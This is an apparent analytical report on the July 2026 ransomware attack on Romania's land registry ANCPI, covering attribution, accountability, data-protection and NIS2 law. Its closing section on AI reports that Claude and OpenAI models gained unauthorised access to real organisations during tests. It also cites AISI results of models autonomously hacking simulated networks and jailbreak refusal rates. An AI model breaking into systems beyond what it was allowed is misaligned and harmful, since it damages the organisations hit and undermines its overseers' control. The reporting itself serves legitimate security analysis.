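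On 17 July Euronews Romania published an interview it had conducted over the messaging app Signal with a person who claimed to be the hacker. The interviewee apologised to Romanians and to IT professionals for the intrusion. Asked whether people should worry about their data, the interviewee answered, "I don't sell this data to just anyone."

The answer implies that the data was for sale to the right buyer, and the advertisement had been online for two days. The seller may have had in mind a criminal who wants two million names and email addresses, so the answer should not have comforted ePay's users. Some readers still took it as reassurance, including ThreatCluster, which headlined its summary of the interview *Hacker Claims Responsibility for ANCPI Attack, Assures Data Not for Sale*.

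The Record could not verify that the interviewee was the attacker. Marin (2026), in *Hackerul care susține că a spart serverele Agenției pentru Cadastru*, likewise refers only to a hacker who claims to have broken into the servers. ThreatCluster's summary mentions a known flaw from 2021, which DNSC confirmed in its report five days after the interview. If the interviewee supplied that detail, it is some evidence that Euronews interviewed the attacker, but the summary gives no source for it.

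### Whether the attacker asked for money

Reports conflict on whether the hacker demanded a ransom, even within one media company. Risky Bulletin's written item of 20 July said the hacker had wiped the registry after a failed extortion attempt. In that day's podcast edition, which Cimpanu also prepared, unnamed sources said the hacker "did not try to extort the agency". Either one version is wrong, or the two editions relied on sources that disagreed. Other sites repeated the written version without adding independent evidence.

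DNSC classed the attack as double extortion, but this does not establish that the attackers made a demand, because investigators could recognise the method from the damage without seeing one. Bursa's summary of DNSC's report describes blackmail as the purpose of copying the data, but mentions no sum, deadline or message to the agency.

There was also a rumour of a €10 million ransom. According to ThreatCluster, the interviewee denied it but added that such discussions were only for the parties concerned, so the denial may have covered only the amount. An attacker still hoping for payment would have had a reason to keep quiet about any talks. ANCPI would have had one too, because DNSC advises victims not to negotiate.

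The attacker's behaviour is also ambiguous. Encryption makes most sense for someone who plans to sell the key, because someone who only wanted to cause damage could have deleted everything. But ByteToBreach advertised the data just two days after starting to encrypt the servers, whereas the attackers who struck the water administration in December 2025 gave it seven days to make contact. A victim has less reason to pay for secrecy once its data is up for sale, although an advertisement can also be a way to pressure the victim.

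The attacker probably hoped at some point to get money from ANCPI. There is no public evidence that a demand reached the agency or that anyone paid. The "failed extortion attempt" that some reports present as fact is possible but unproven.

### Who ByteToBreach might be

Dan Cîmpean, DNSC's director, said in July that the authorities believed ByteToBreach was an initial access broker. These brokers break into poorly protected networks and sell access to other criminals, who then steal or encrypt data. Cîmpean did not think a state was behind the attack, and said investigators suspected that ByteToBreach was in Algeria.

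The broker label does not fit the attack on ANCPI very well. A broker who wants to sell access has good reason to leave the network running and the victim unaware, but this attacker copied data, encrypted servers and deleted virtual machines. A customer of the broker might have done the damage, but DNSC attributes the whole attack to ByteToBreach. It is also unclear whether ByteToBreach is one person, since most accounts describe an individual but Bursa describes a group.

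KELA, which examined the leaked files, describes ByteToBreach as closer to an ordinary data thief. In comments that Help Net Security published, it said ByteToBreach gets into networks by methods including phishing, and sometimes by guessing passwords or finding badly configured systems. The seller then takes employee records, databases and backups and sells or leaks them. KELA also said victims had later confirmed some of the stolen data, so many of the seller's earlier claims had some basis. That was a good reason to take the claim about ANCPI seriously in the first week, but not to believe every item in the advertisement.

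The seller's history also supports Cîmpean's view that the motive was money. KELA lists governments, banks and airlines among the seller's victims, and Cimpanu reports that the same hacker targeted Sweden's e-government portal earlier in 2026. Nothing public suggests that a state was hiding behind a criminal's name, though that is possible. ThreatCluster goes too far when it writes that the authorities have "confirmed" that the hacker is not a state actor, because Cîmpean was describing what they believed less than a week after the outage began.

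KELA has publicly named a man in Algeria as the person behind ByteToBreach. The Record wrote on 20 July that the Romanian authorities had not verified this, and no court has examined KELA's evidence. DNSC's suspicion about Algeria may come from KELA's research, so it may not be independent support. Security companies often identify hackers by tracing reused nicknames, email addresses and passwords. This can work well, but it can also lead to someone whose accounts the hacker stole.

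### The minister and the hearing

On 20 July Irineu Darau, the acting minister whose portfolio included digital transformation, said it was "entirely ANCPI's responsibility" to isolate its vulnerabilities and fix them quickly. According to Agerpres, he said that ANCPI had in recent years exchanged many letters with DNSC, and possibly with other institutions, and that it could have done much more to prevent an attack. He thanked DNSC for sending specialists immediately.

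This is a fair description of who had to install updates. ANCPI ran the systems, and nobody else could change its administrators' passwords. But it was also convenient for the minister, because ANCPI comes under a different ministry, the one for development. Darau also said the state needed to pay cybersecurity experts far better and that without them it was only pretending to do cybersecurity. An agency can't change public pay scales by itself, so the government and Parliament were partly responsible, at least on this point.

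Parliament's information technology committees took up the question in early September. The 2021 warning that Anton Rog described there had also gone to the prime minister and the development ministry, and Novacovici links it to the governments of Florin Cîțu and Nicolae Ciucă. Ciucă replaced Cîțu in November 2021, so the warning could have reached either of them or been lost in the handover. It is unclear what their offices or the ministry did with it. If Rog's account is right, ANCPI's superiors had almost five years to demand repairs.

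Marius Humelnicu, a Social Democrat senator, found it inexplicable that ANCPI had received specific warnings and not acted. According to Agerpres, he wanted the agency's head held to account and asked why that person had neither resigned nor been dismissed. The committee chair, Radu Mihaiu of the Save Romania Union (USR), put more weight on a general failure. He believed old equipment stayed in use because the managers of public institutions did not understand the danger of cyberattacks.

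Both men's parties had governed during the years in question. USR was in Cîțu's coalition until September 2021, and the Social Democrats joined the government under Ciucă two months later. That may help explain why the hearing, as Agerpres reports it, focused more on the agency than on the ministers above it, though it doesn't make the two men's criticism wrong.

ANCPI's representatives talked mainly about the recovery. Its deputy director-general, Mircea Popa, told the committees that the agency would be fully back in operation by the following week. Agerpres reports no explanation from ANCPI for not answering the 2021 warnings, which was the main accusation against it.

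The case for dismissing the agency's head, Laurențiu Blaga, depends partly on what Blaga knew and when. Blaga would have little excuse for receiving the warnings and still leaving the console without a second factor, but the case would be weaker if Blaga had inherited the problem and been unable to get money to fix it. Accounts of the hearing don't establish which happened, and it is unclear whether Blaga kept the job through the autumn. Mihaiu estimated that over a hundred institutions were equally exposed, which suggests that a dismissal would have done more to warn other directors than to fix the problem.

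### The authority that never inspected ANCPI

On 6 November the investigative site Snoop published Stan's (2026) *INVESTIGAȚIE Directoratul Național de Nesecuritate Cibernetică*, whose title changes the directorate's name to "National Directorate of Cyber Insecurity". It reported that DNSC had inspected neither ANCPI nor dozens of other important institutions. Europa FM's *Peste 50 de instituții publice nu au fost niciodată controlate de DNSC* (2026) reports that more than 50 public institutions had never had a DNSC inspection. Of the 43 hospitals that answered Snoop's questions, DNSC had inspected one, the Fundeni Institute in Bucharest, in the five years since the directorate was created.

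These figures cover only the institutions that chose to reply, so they are a minimum, not an estimate for the whole public sector. The 42 uninspected hospitals probably make up most of the total. Even so, one inspected hospital out of 43 is very few, especially after the 2024 attack that affected 26 hospitals.

Cîmpean told Snoop that ANCPI had not been in DNSC's register of supervised organisations and had joined it only after the attack. Darau had said in July that institutions with critical infrastructure must register, so ANCPI was apparently at fault here too. But if DNSC's inspectors only visit registered organisations, the most careless ones can avoid inspection by not registering. DNSC knew that the national land registry existed and, if Darau was right about the letters, had been writing to ANCPI for years, so it could have asked why the agency was not registered.

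Lack of staff is a better excuse. DNSC told Snoop that it had filled fewer than 20 per cent of its posts. An authority that short of staff may reasonably prefer to send out thousands of automated warnings, which take little work, rather than spend weeks inspecting one agency. But an institution can ignore a warning, as ANCPI seems to have done. An inspector who asked to see the virtualisation console would have found unsupported software and administrators signing in with only a password. These are basic checks, and DNSC has stressed how simple the attack was.

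When asked how many of its employees held management positions, DNSC said the number was an official secret. Cîmpean explained that Iran, North Korea, Russia and other unfriendly parties should not find out. This explanation is hard to take seriously, because DNSC had just disclosed that four fifths of its posts were empty, which would surely interest a hostile state more.

Snoop also found that, besides specialists on loan from the interior ministry, the defence ministry and the Romanian Intelligence Service, DNSC had cybersecurity policy staff who came from other fields. One had been a legal adviser at a coffin manufacturer, another had done marketing for Chinese companies, and a third had lost a job at the Romanian postal service. The legal adviser's previous employer is a weak argument against the hire, because much policy work is legal drafting, for which a legal adviser may be well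 suited. The shortage of people who can examine a network is more worrying.

DNSC also replied that the incidents had not counted as cybersecurity crises. That may be correct under the formal criteria, but it is hard to reconcile with DNSC's own ranking of the ANCPI attack among the worst in the history of Romania's public sector.

DNSC's technical findings, such as the number of deleted machines, remain credible, because Snoop criticises its supervision and not its forensic work. DNSC's emphasis on how easily ANCPI could have prevented the attack calls for more caution, because DNSC's own inspectors might have found the same problems, and DNSC has an interest in keeping attention on ANCPI.

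### The criminal case

The water administration filed a complaint after it was attacked, and DIICOT, the prosecutors' office for organised crime and terrorism, opened a criminal case, Informat.ro reported. The suspected crimes included illegal access to computer systems and disrupting their operation. ANCPI had the same grounds for a complaint, and someone probably filed one, but no case has been publicly confirmed. In July, Bursa accused the government of hiding behind the "confidentiality of the investigation", which could mean a criminal investigation or only DNSC's technical one.

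Romania's Criminal Code punishes breaking into a protected computer system with two to seven years in prison. If the attacker is an Algerian citizen living in Algeria, Romania would probably have trouble enforcing that law. The European arrest warrant does not apply in Algeria, which, like many countries, does not normally extradite its own citizens. Romania could ask Algeria to prosecute, or wait for the suspect to travel abroad.

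The second approach sometimes works, but it depends on having the right person. The 20 July podcast edition also covered a case in which Armenian authorities arrested a suspected member of a ransomware group at Yerevan airport on an Interpol warrant. Russian media claimed that the Armenian authorities had caught a different man with the same name. Romanian prosecutors would need to independently verify KELA's identification before asking another country to act on it.

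### Personal data and compensation

The theft of about two million ePay user records brings the attack under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that learns of a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify its national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

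ANCPI had reason to suspect a breach from 15 July, when the data went on sale. Even if the 72-hour notification period started only with DNSC's report of 22 July, it ended on 25 July. It is still unclear whether ANCPI notified the authority in time or whether the authority has opened an investigation.

The second duty is easier to assess. The regulation allows a public announcement in place of two million individual messages if sending them would take disproportionate effort, but the announcement must explain in plain language what happened to the data. In its statement of 27 July, the government told ePay users to change their passwords but did not tell them about the theft. Unless ANCPI also wrote to the users or published a fuller notice, it probably did not meet the requirement.

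Any fine would be small, because Romanian law protects public bodies from the regulation's highest penalties. The authority first issues a warning with a corrective plan. If the institution does not follow the plan, the authority can fine it up to 200,000 lei, roughly what ANCPI paid for eight months of its protection service.

Claims from users could cost more. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, which had exposed the data of millions of people. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the hacked organisation must prove that it was adequate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. ANCPI would find it hard to defend a public sign-in service with a flaw that had been known for five years. Each user would still have to show actual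 damage, and the compensation for exposure of a name, an email address and a password hash might not be worth a lawsuit.

Ispas and colleagues see good arguments that, for buyers and sellers who missed a contractual date because of the outage, it counts as force majeure, an outside event that the parties could neither foresee nor overcome. Their obligations would then be suspended for a reasonable time. Neither could ask a court for a judgment in place of the final contract, since that requires the other side to have refused without justification. A party relying on force majeure must notify the other within a reasonable time or risk paying damages. ANCPI could hardly use the same defence against someone who had lost money, because the intelligence service says it had warned the agency.

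### The European rules on cybersecurity

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires public administrations and important companies to manage the risks to their networks. Romania put it into national law with Emergency Ordinance 155/2024. The directive's measures include backups, handling of known vulnerabilities, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. ANCPI fell short on all of these, at least in part, so DNSC would have had strong grounds to allege a breach if it had inspected the agency under these rules.

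Registration is a separate duty. DNSC's first deadline for it was in September 2025, so ANCPI was about ten months late when the attacker struck. The other duties depend on what an organisation does and in principle apply even if it hasn't registered, but the delay meant that nobody checked whether ANCPI was meeting them.

ANCPI did better on reporting. The directive requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. ANCPI first notified DNSC on 14 July, which was on time if its staff noticed the attack that morning, or less than a day late if they noticed it on the 13th.

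NIS2 also makes an organisation's leaders responsible for approving and overseeing its security measures, which is relevant to Humelnicu's demand for accountability. But it leaves the liability of public officials to national law and lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies. There is no public sign that DNSC has penalised ANCPI or any of its managers.

### Law 119/2026

On 3 July 2026, a week before the attacker got in, Romania published another law that deals with some of the weaknesses the attack exposed. CMS's *Romania implements public platform for digital infrastructure* (2026) explains that Law 119/2026 creates a central inventory of the state's digital resources, including websites, applications, licences and hardware. The law takes effect on 3 January 2027. Institutions then have six months to register everything they own, use or administer, and must afterwards report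 changes within 15 days, or five in urgent cases.

Each institution must appoint a digital representative to keep its entries up to date, and its head is liable if it does not. Fines range from 5,000 to 10,000 lei (about €2,000 at most), which is unlikely to deter a large agency. Unregistered systems also cannot receive money for modernisation, which is a stronger incentive. But this rule could backfire, because an old, unregistered system may be the one that most urgently needs replacing.

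The law is not part of Romania's NIS2 legislation, but it makes every registered resource subject to the same ordinance. The Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania will monitor compliance, and institutions will continue to report incidents to DNSC. Anyone will be able to look up which institution a public website belongs to. That might have helped ePay's users after the theft, when a criminal with their email addresses could have sent them to a fake copy of the site.

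The inventory probably would not have prevented the attack. If the intelligence service's account is right, ANCPI had known about serious weaknesses since 2021 and did not need a list to discover them. The authorities above it would have benefited more. With an inventory that recorded software versions, they could have searched for every institution still using an unsupported virtualisation console and started with the most important ones. The government has yet to adopt the technical rules that will determine whether the platform contains that much detail.

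The inventory will also depend on institutions registering themselves, the step at which DNSC's supervision of ANCPI failed. A complete list of the state's old and vulnerable systems would be very valuable to someone like ByteToBreach. The law lets only the digitalisation authority and a few other bodies see the most sensitive entries, and those bodies will need better security than ANCPI had for its administrators' passwords.

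## Whether AI played any part in the attack

There is no public evidence that the attacker used AI against ANCPI. The published findings from DNSC's interim report, including those in Hulea's summary, name no AI tool. The testimony to Parliament that Agerpres covered in September was about missing updates, weak passwords and unanswered warnings.

The available information about ByteToBreach does not point to AI either. According to Cimpanu, KELA published a profile of the seller in December 2025, seven months before the attack. When KELA later commented on the seller's methods, it mentioned ordinary techniques such as phishing. The Record and Marin report that the supposed hacker talked about the stolen data and the motive for the attack in the Euronews Romania interview.

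The lack of any mention of AI is only weak evidence that the attacker did not use it. DNSC was trying to establish how the attacker got in and what ANCPI had lost, and asking a chatbot for help on one's own computer leaves no trace in the victim's network. The interview is even less informative, because a seller of stolen data might boast about using AI or might leave it out so that customers admire the seller's own skill.

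### What AI could have contributed

The attack was simple enough to be explained without AI. It relied on old flaws, openly available programs and reused passwords. An experienced criminal could have taken much the same steps in 2022, when AI models could have given very little help.

But the attack's simplicity is also consistent with the use of AI, since routine technical work is where AI saves the most time. The attacker had to deal with seven different products in four days, and could have asked a model how an unfamiliar one worked. A model could also have written short scripts or searched the stolen source code for passwords. The encryption program was basic enough that either a model or a competent programmer working without help could have written it.

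Criminals also use AI after a break-in. Cimpanu's newsletter of 20 July describes a group, FulcrumSec, that breaks into companies by simple means and then uses AI to gain more leverage in extortion negotiations. ByteToBreach had two million user records and a large amount of code to sort through, so AI would have been useful at that stage too. DNSC could not have detected such use from ANCPI's side.

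It is therefore quite plausible that the attacker used AI for some of the scripting or searching, as many programmers did by 2026. There is much less reason to think the attack was run by an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself.

### What would count as evidence

ANCPI's logs could in principle show signs of an AI agent. An agent may work through the night at a steady pace, try many variations of a failed command within minutes, and leave unusually tidy explanations in the scripts it writes. These signs would not be conclusive, because ordinary automated tools are just as fast and people copy scripts from each other. ANCPI also kept too few logs for such an analysis to reveal much.

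A recovered tool could be better evidence. If a program on one of ANCPI's servers contacted an AI service, or contained the key to an account with one, that would be hard to explain unless the attackers had used AI. People were using hidden programs of the kind Rescana describes long before AI agents existed.

The best evidence of whether AI was used would probably be on the attacker's own computers. Cybersecurity News Digester's *Weekly Review, 2026-07-27* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes a case from Thailand that began weeks before the attack on ANCPI. An intruder in the finance ministry's network let an open-source AI agent run commands without asking for approval. Researchers learned of this because the intruder left about 470 megabytes of files and logs exposed on a server in Hong Kong. The ministry has not confirmed the breach, but the Romanian case lacks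 evidence of this kind. DNSC found a command for sending ANCPI's domain controller to an outside server, so investigators could try to seize at least that machine.

AI companies also have records of how people use their models. Mediafax's *După OpenAI, și Anthropic admite că modelele sale au atacat sisteme reale* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 sessions of its own security tests and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. A company can also search customers' accounts if it has kept the data and knows what to look for. Searching records from early July for ANCPI's web addresses would be a reasonable start, but it would miss an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private hardware, because no company would hold the logs.

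Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion in the same month as the attack on ANCPI, and OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried it out during a test. No AI company is known to have made a comparable statement about ANCPI.

Later in 2026 such reports became more common. *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (Ilie, 2026) reported that in November Google described an AI system that Russian-speaking hackers could use to find and exploit flaws without human intervention. On 5 December *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI* (Marin, 2026) reported suspicions that hackers linked to China had used advanced AI tools to enter several American agencies' systems. These cases make it more plausible that criminals were using AI in July, but they are not evidence about this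 criminal. No Romanian official is known to have voiced a suspicion that AI was used in the attack.

### What AI models could do by 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model a goal to reach without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the institute deliberately left a route for the model to find. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, gentic.news reported, and a later version succeeded in six. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of the cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly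 matched it within weeks, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

The institute then built harder ranges. The most difficult, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted attack route (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It also has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protection software that runs automatically (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The model started on a machine connected to the network, with no account on the company's systems, and had to obtain the password hash of the research section's main administrator.

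| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report | not reported |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
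| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had spent five months designing and building the range and had expected it to remain difficult for some time. Both Astra models did original security research to get through it, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

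Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, which the institute compared to an attacker already having a foothold. One of Windows' defences against password theft was off for technical reasons. However, the models had no internet access or human guidance, and the institute regards the result as a minimum.

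*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, is somewhat more cautious. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since Zero Energy was not fully hardened: it had a setup error and lacked a Windows defence. The difference has little bearing on ANCPI, whose systems were nowhere near fully hardened.

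### What an attacker could have used in July

The Zero Energy results show what AI could do in December, five months after the attack on ANCPI. OpenAI still described Astra as "an upcoming model" when it wrote about the Hugging Face intrusion, which became public on 16 July. An outside criminal is therefore very unlikely to have had access to Astra on 10 July.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is a better guide to what an attacker could have done with AI. It failed on Zero Energy but did well on shorter tasks, with Irregular reporting average success rates of 94 per cent on network attack exercises and 85 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws. A model like this could have been a capable assistant to someone who chose the targets and corrected its mistakes, even if it could not have completed a difficult attack by itself.

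GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards would have hindered an attacker, but they could have been overcome. When OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, Sol refused 59 per cent of these requests for forbidden help with hacking and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. Some of Sol's answers may have been of little use, but a patient attacker could have rephrased a request until one worked. Many of the attacker's requests would also have looked innocent, since administrators ask how to manage virtual machines every day.

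### How the test networks compare with ANCPI's

ANCPI's defences were more like those in The Last Ones than those in Zero Energy. Zero Energy has a separate management network, automatic protection software and all but the most recent updates, and ANCPI fell short on all three.

ANCPI's network was harder to attack in other respects because it was large and old. It had 1,083 virtual machines, many applications and software from several decades, so an agent could easily get lost or break something that drew attention. The models in Zero Energy also had less to do. They started on a machine connected to the network and could stop once they had the password hash, whereas ANCPI's attacker had to get in from the internet and went on to copy data, encrypt servers and delete backups.

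The institute cautions that Zero Energy runs entirely on its own servers, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. This difference matters less for a comparison with ANCPI, which ran its main applications on its own servers until after the attack.

The test's lack of defenders also matters less here than it would for a network where people respond to alarms within minutes. At ANCPI, nobody detected the intruder for 86 hours, so for most of the attack the agency's network was effectively as unguarded as the simulated one.

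The pace of the attack does not suggest an autonomous agent. According to gentic.news, the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. ANCPI's attacker entered on Friday afternoon and reached the console on Monday, which was enough time for a skilled person to do a similar amount of work, even with breaks for sleep. The timing doesn't rule out an agent, because one with a human supervisor could have kept to the same schedule.

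A model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra would leave defenders less time. At ANCPI, at least 53 hours passed between the entry and the first destruction, more than three times the model's median time on Zero Energy. The model's median cost there was $168, slightly less than ANCPI paid for one day of its protection service. At that price, an attempt on each of the roughly 100 Romanian institutions that Radu Mihaiu considered equally exposed would cost about $17,000. The real cost could be considerably higher, because their networks may be larger than the simulated one and the attacker would first have to get past the model's safeguards.
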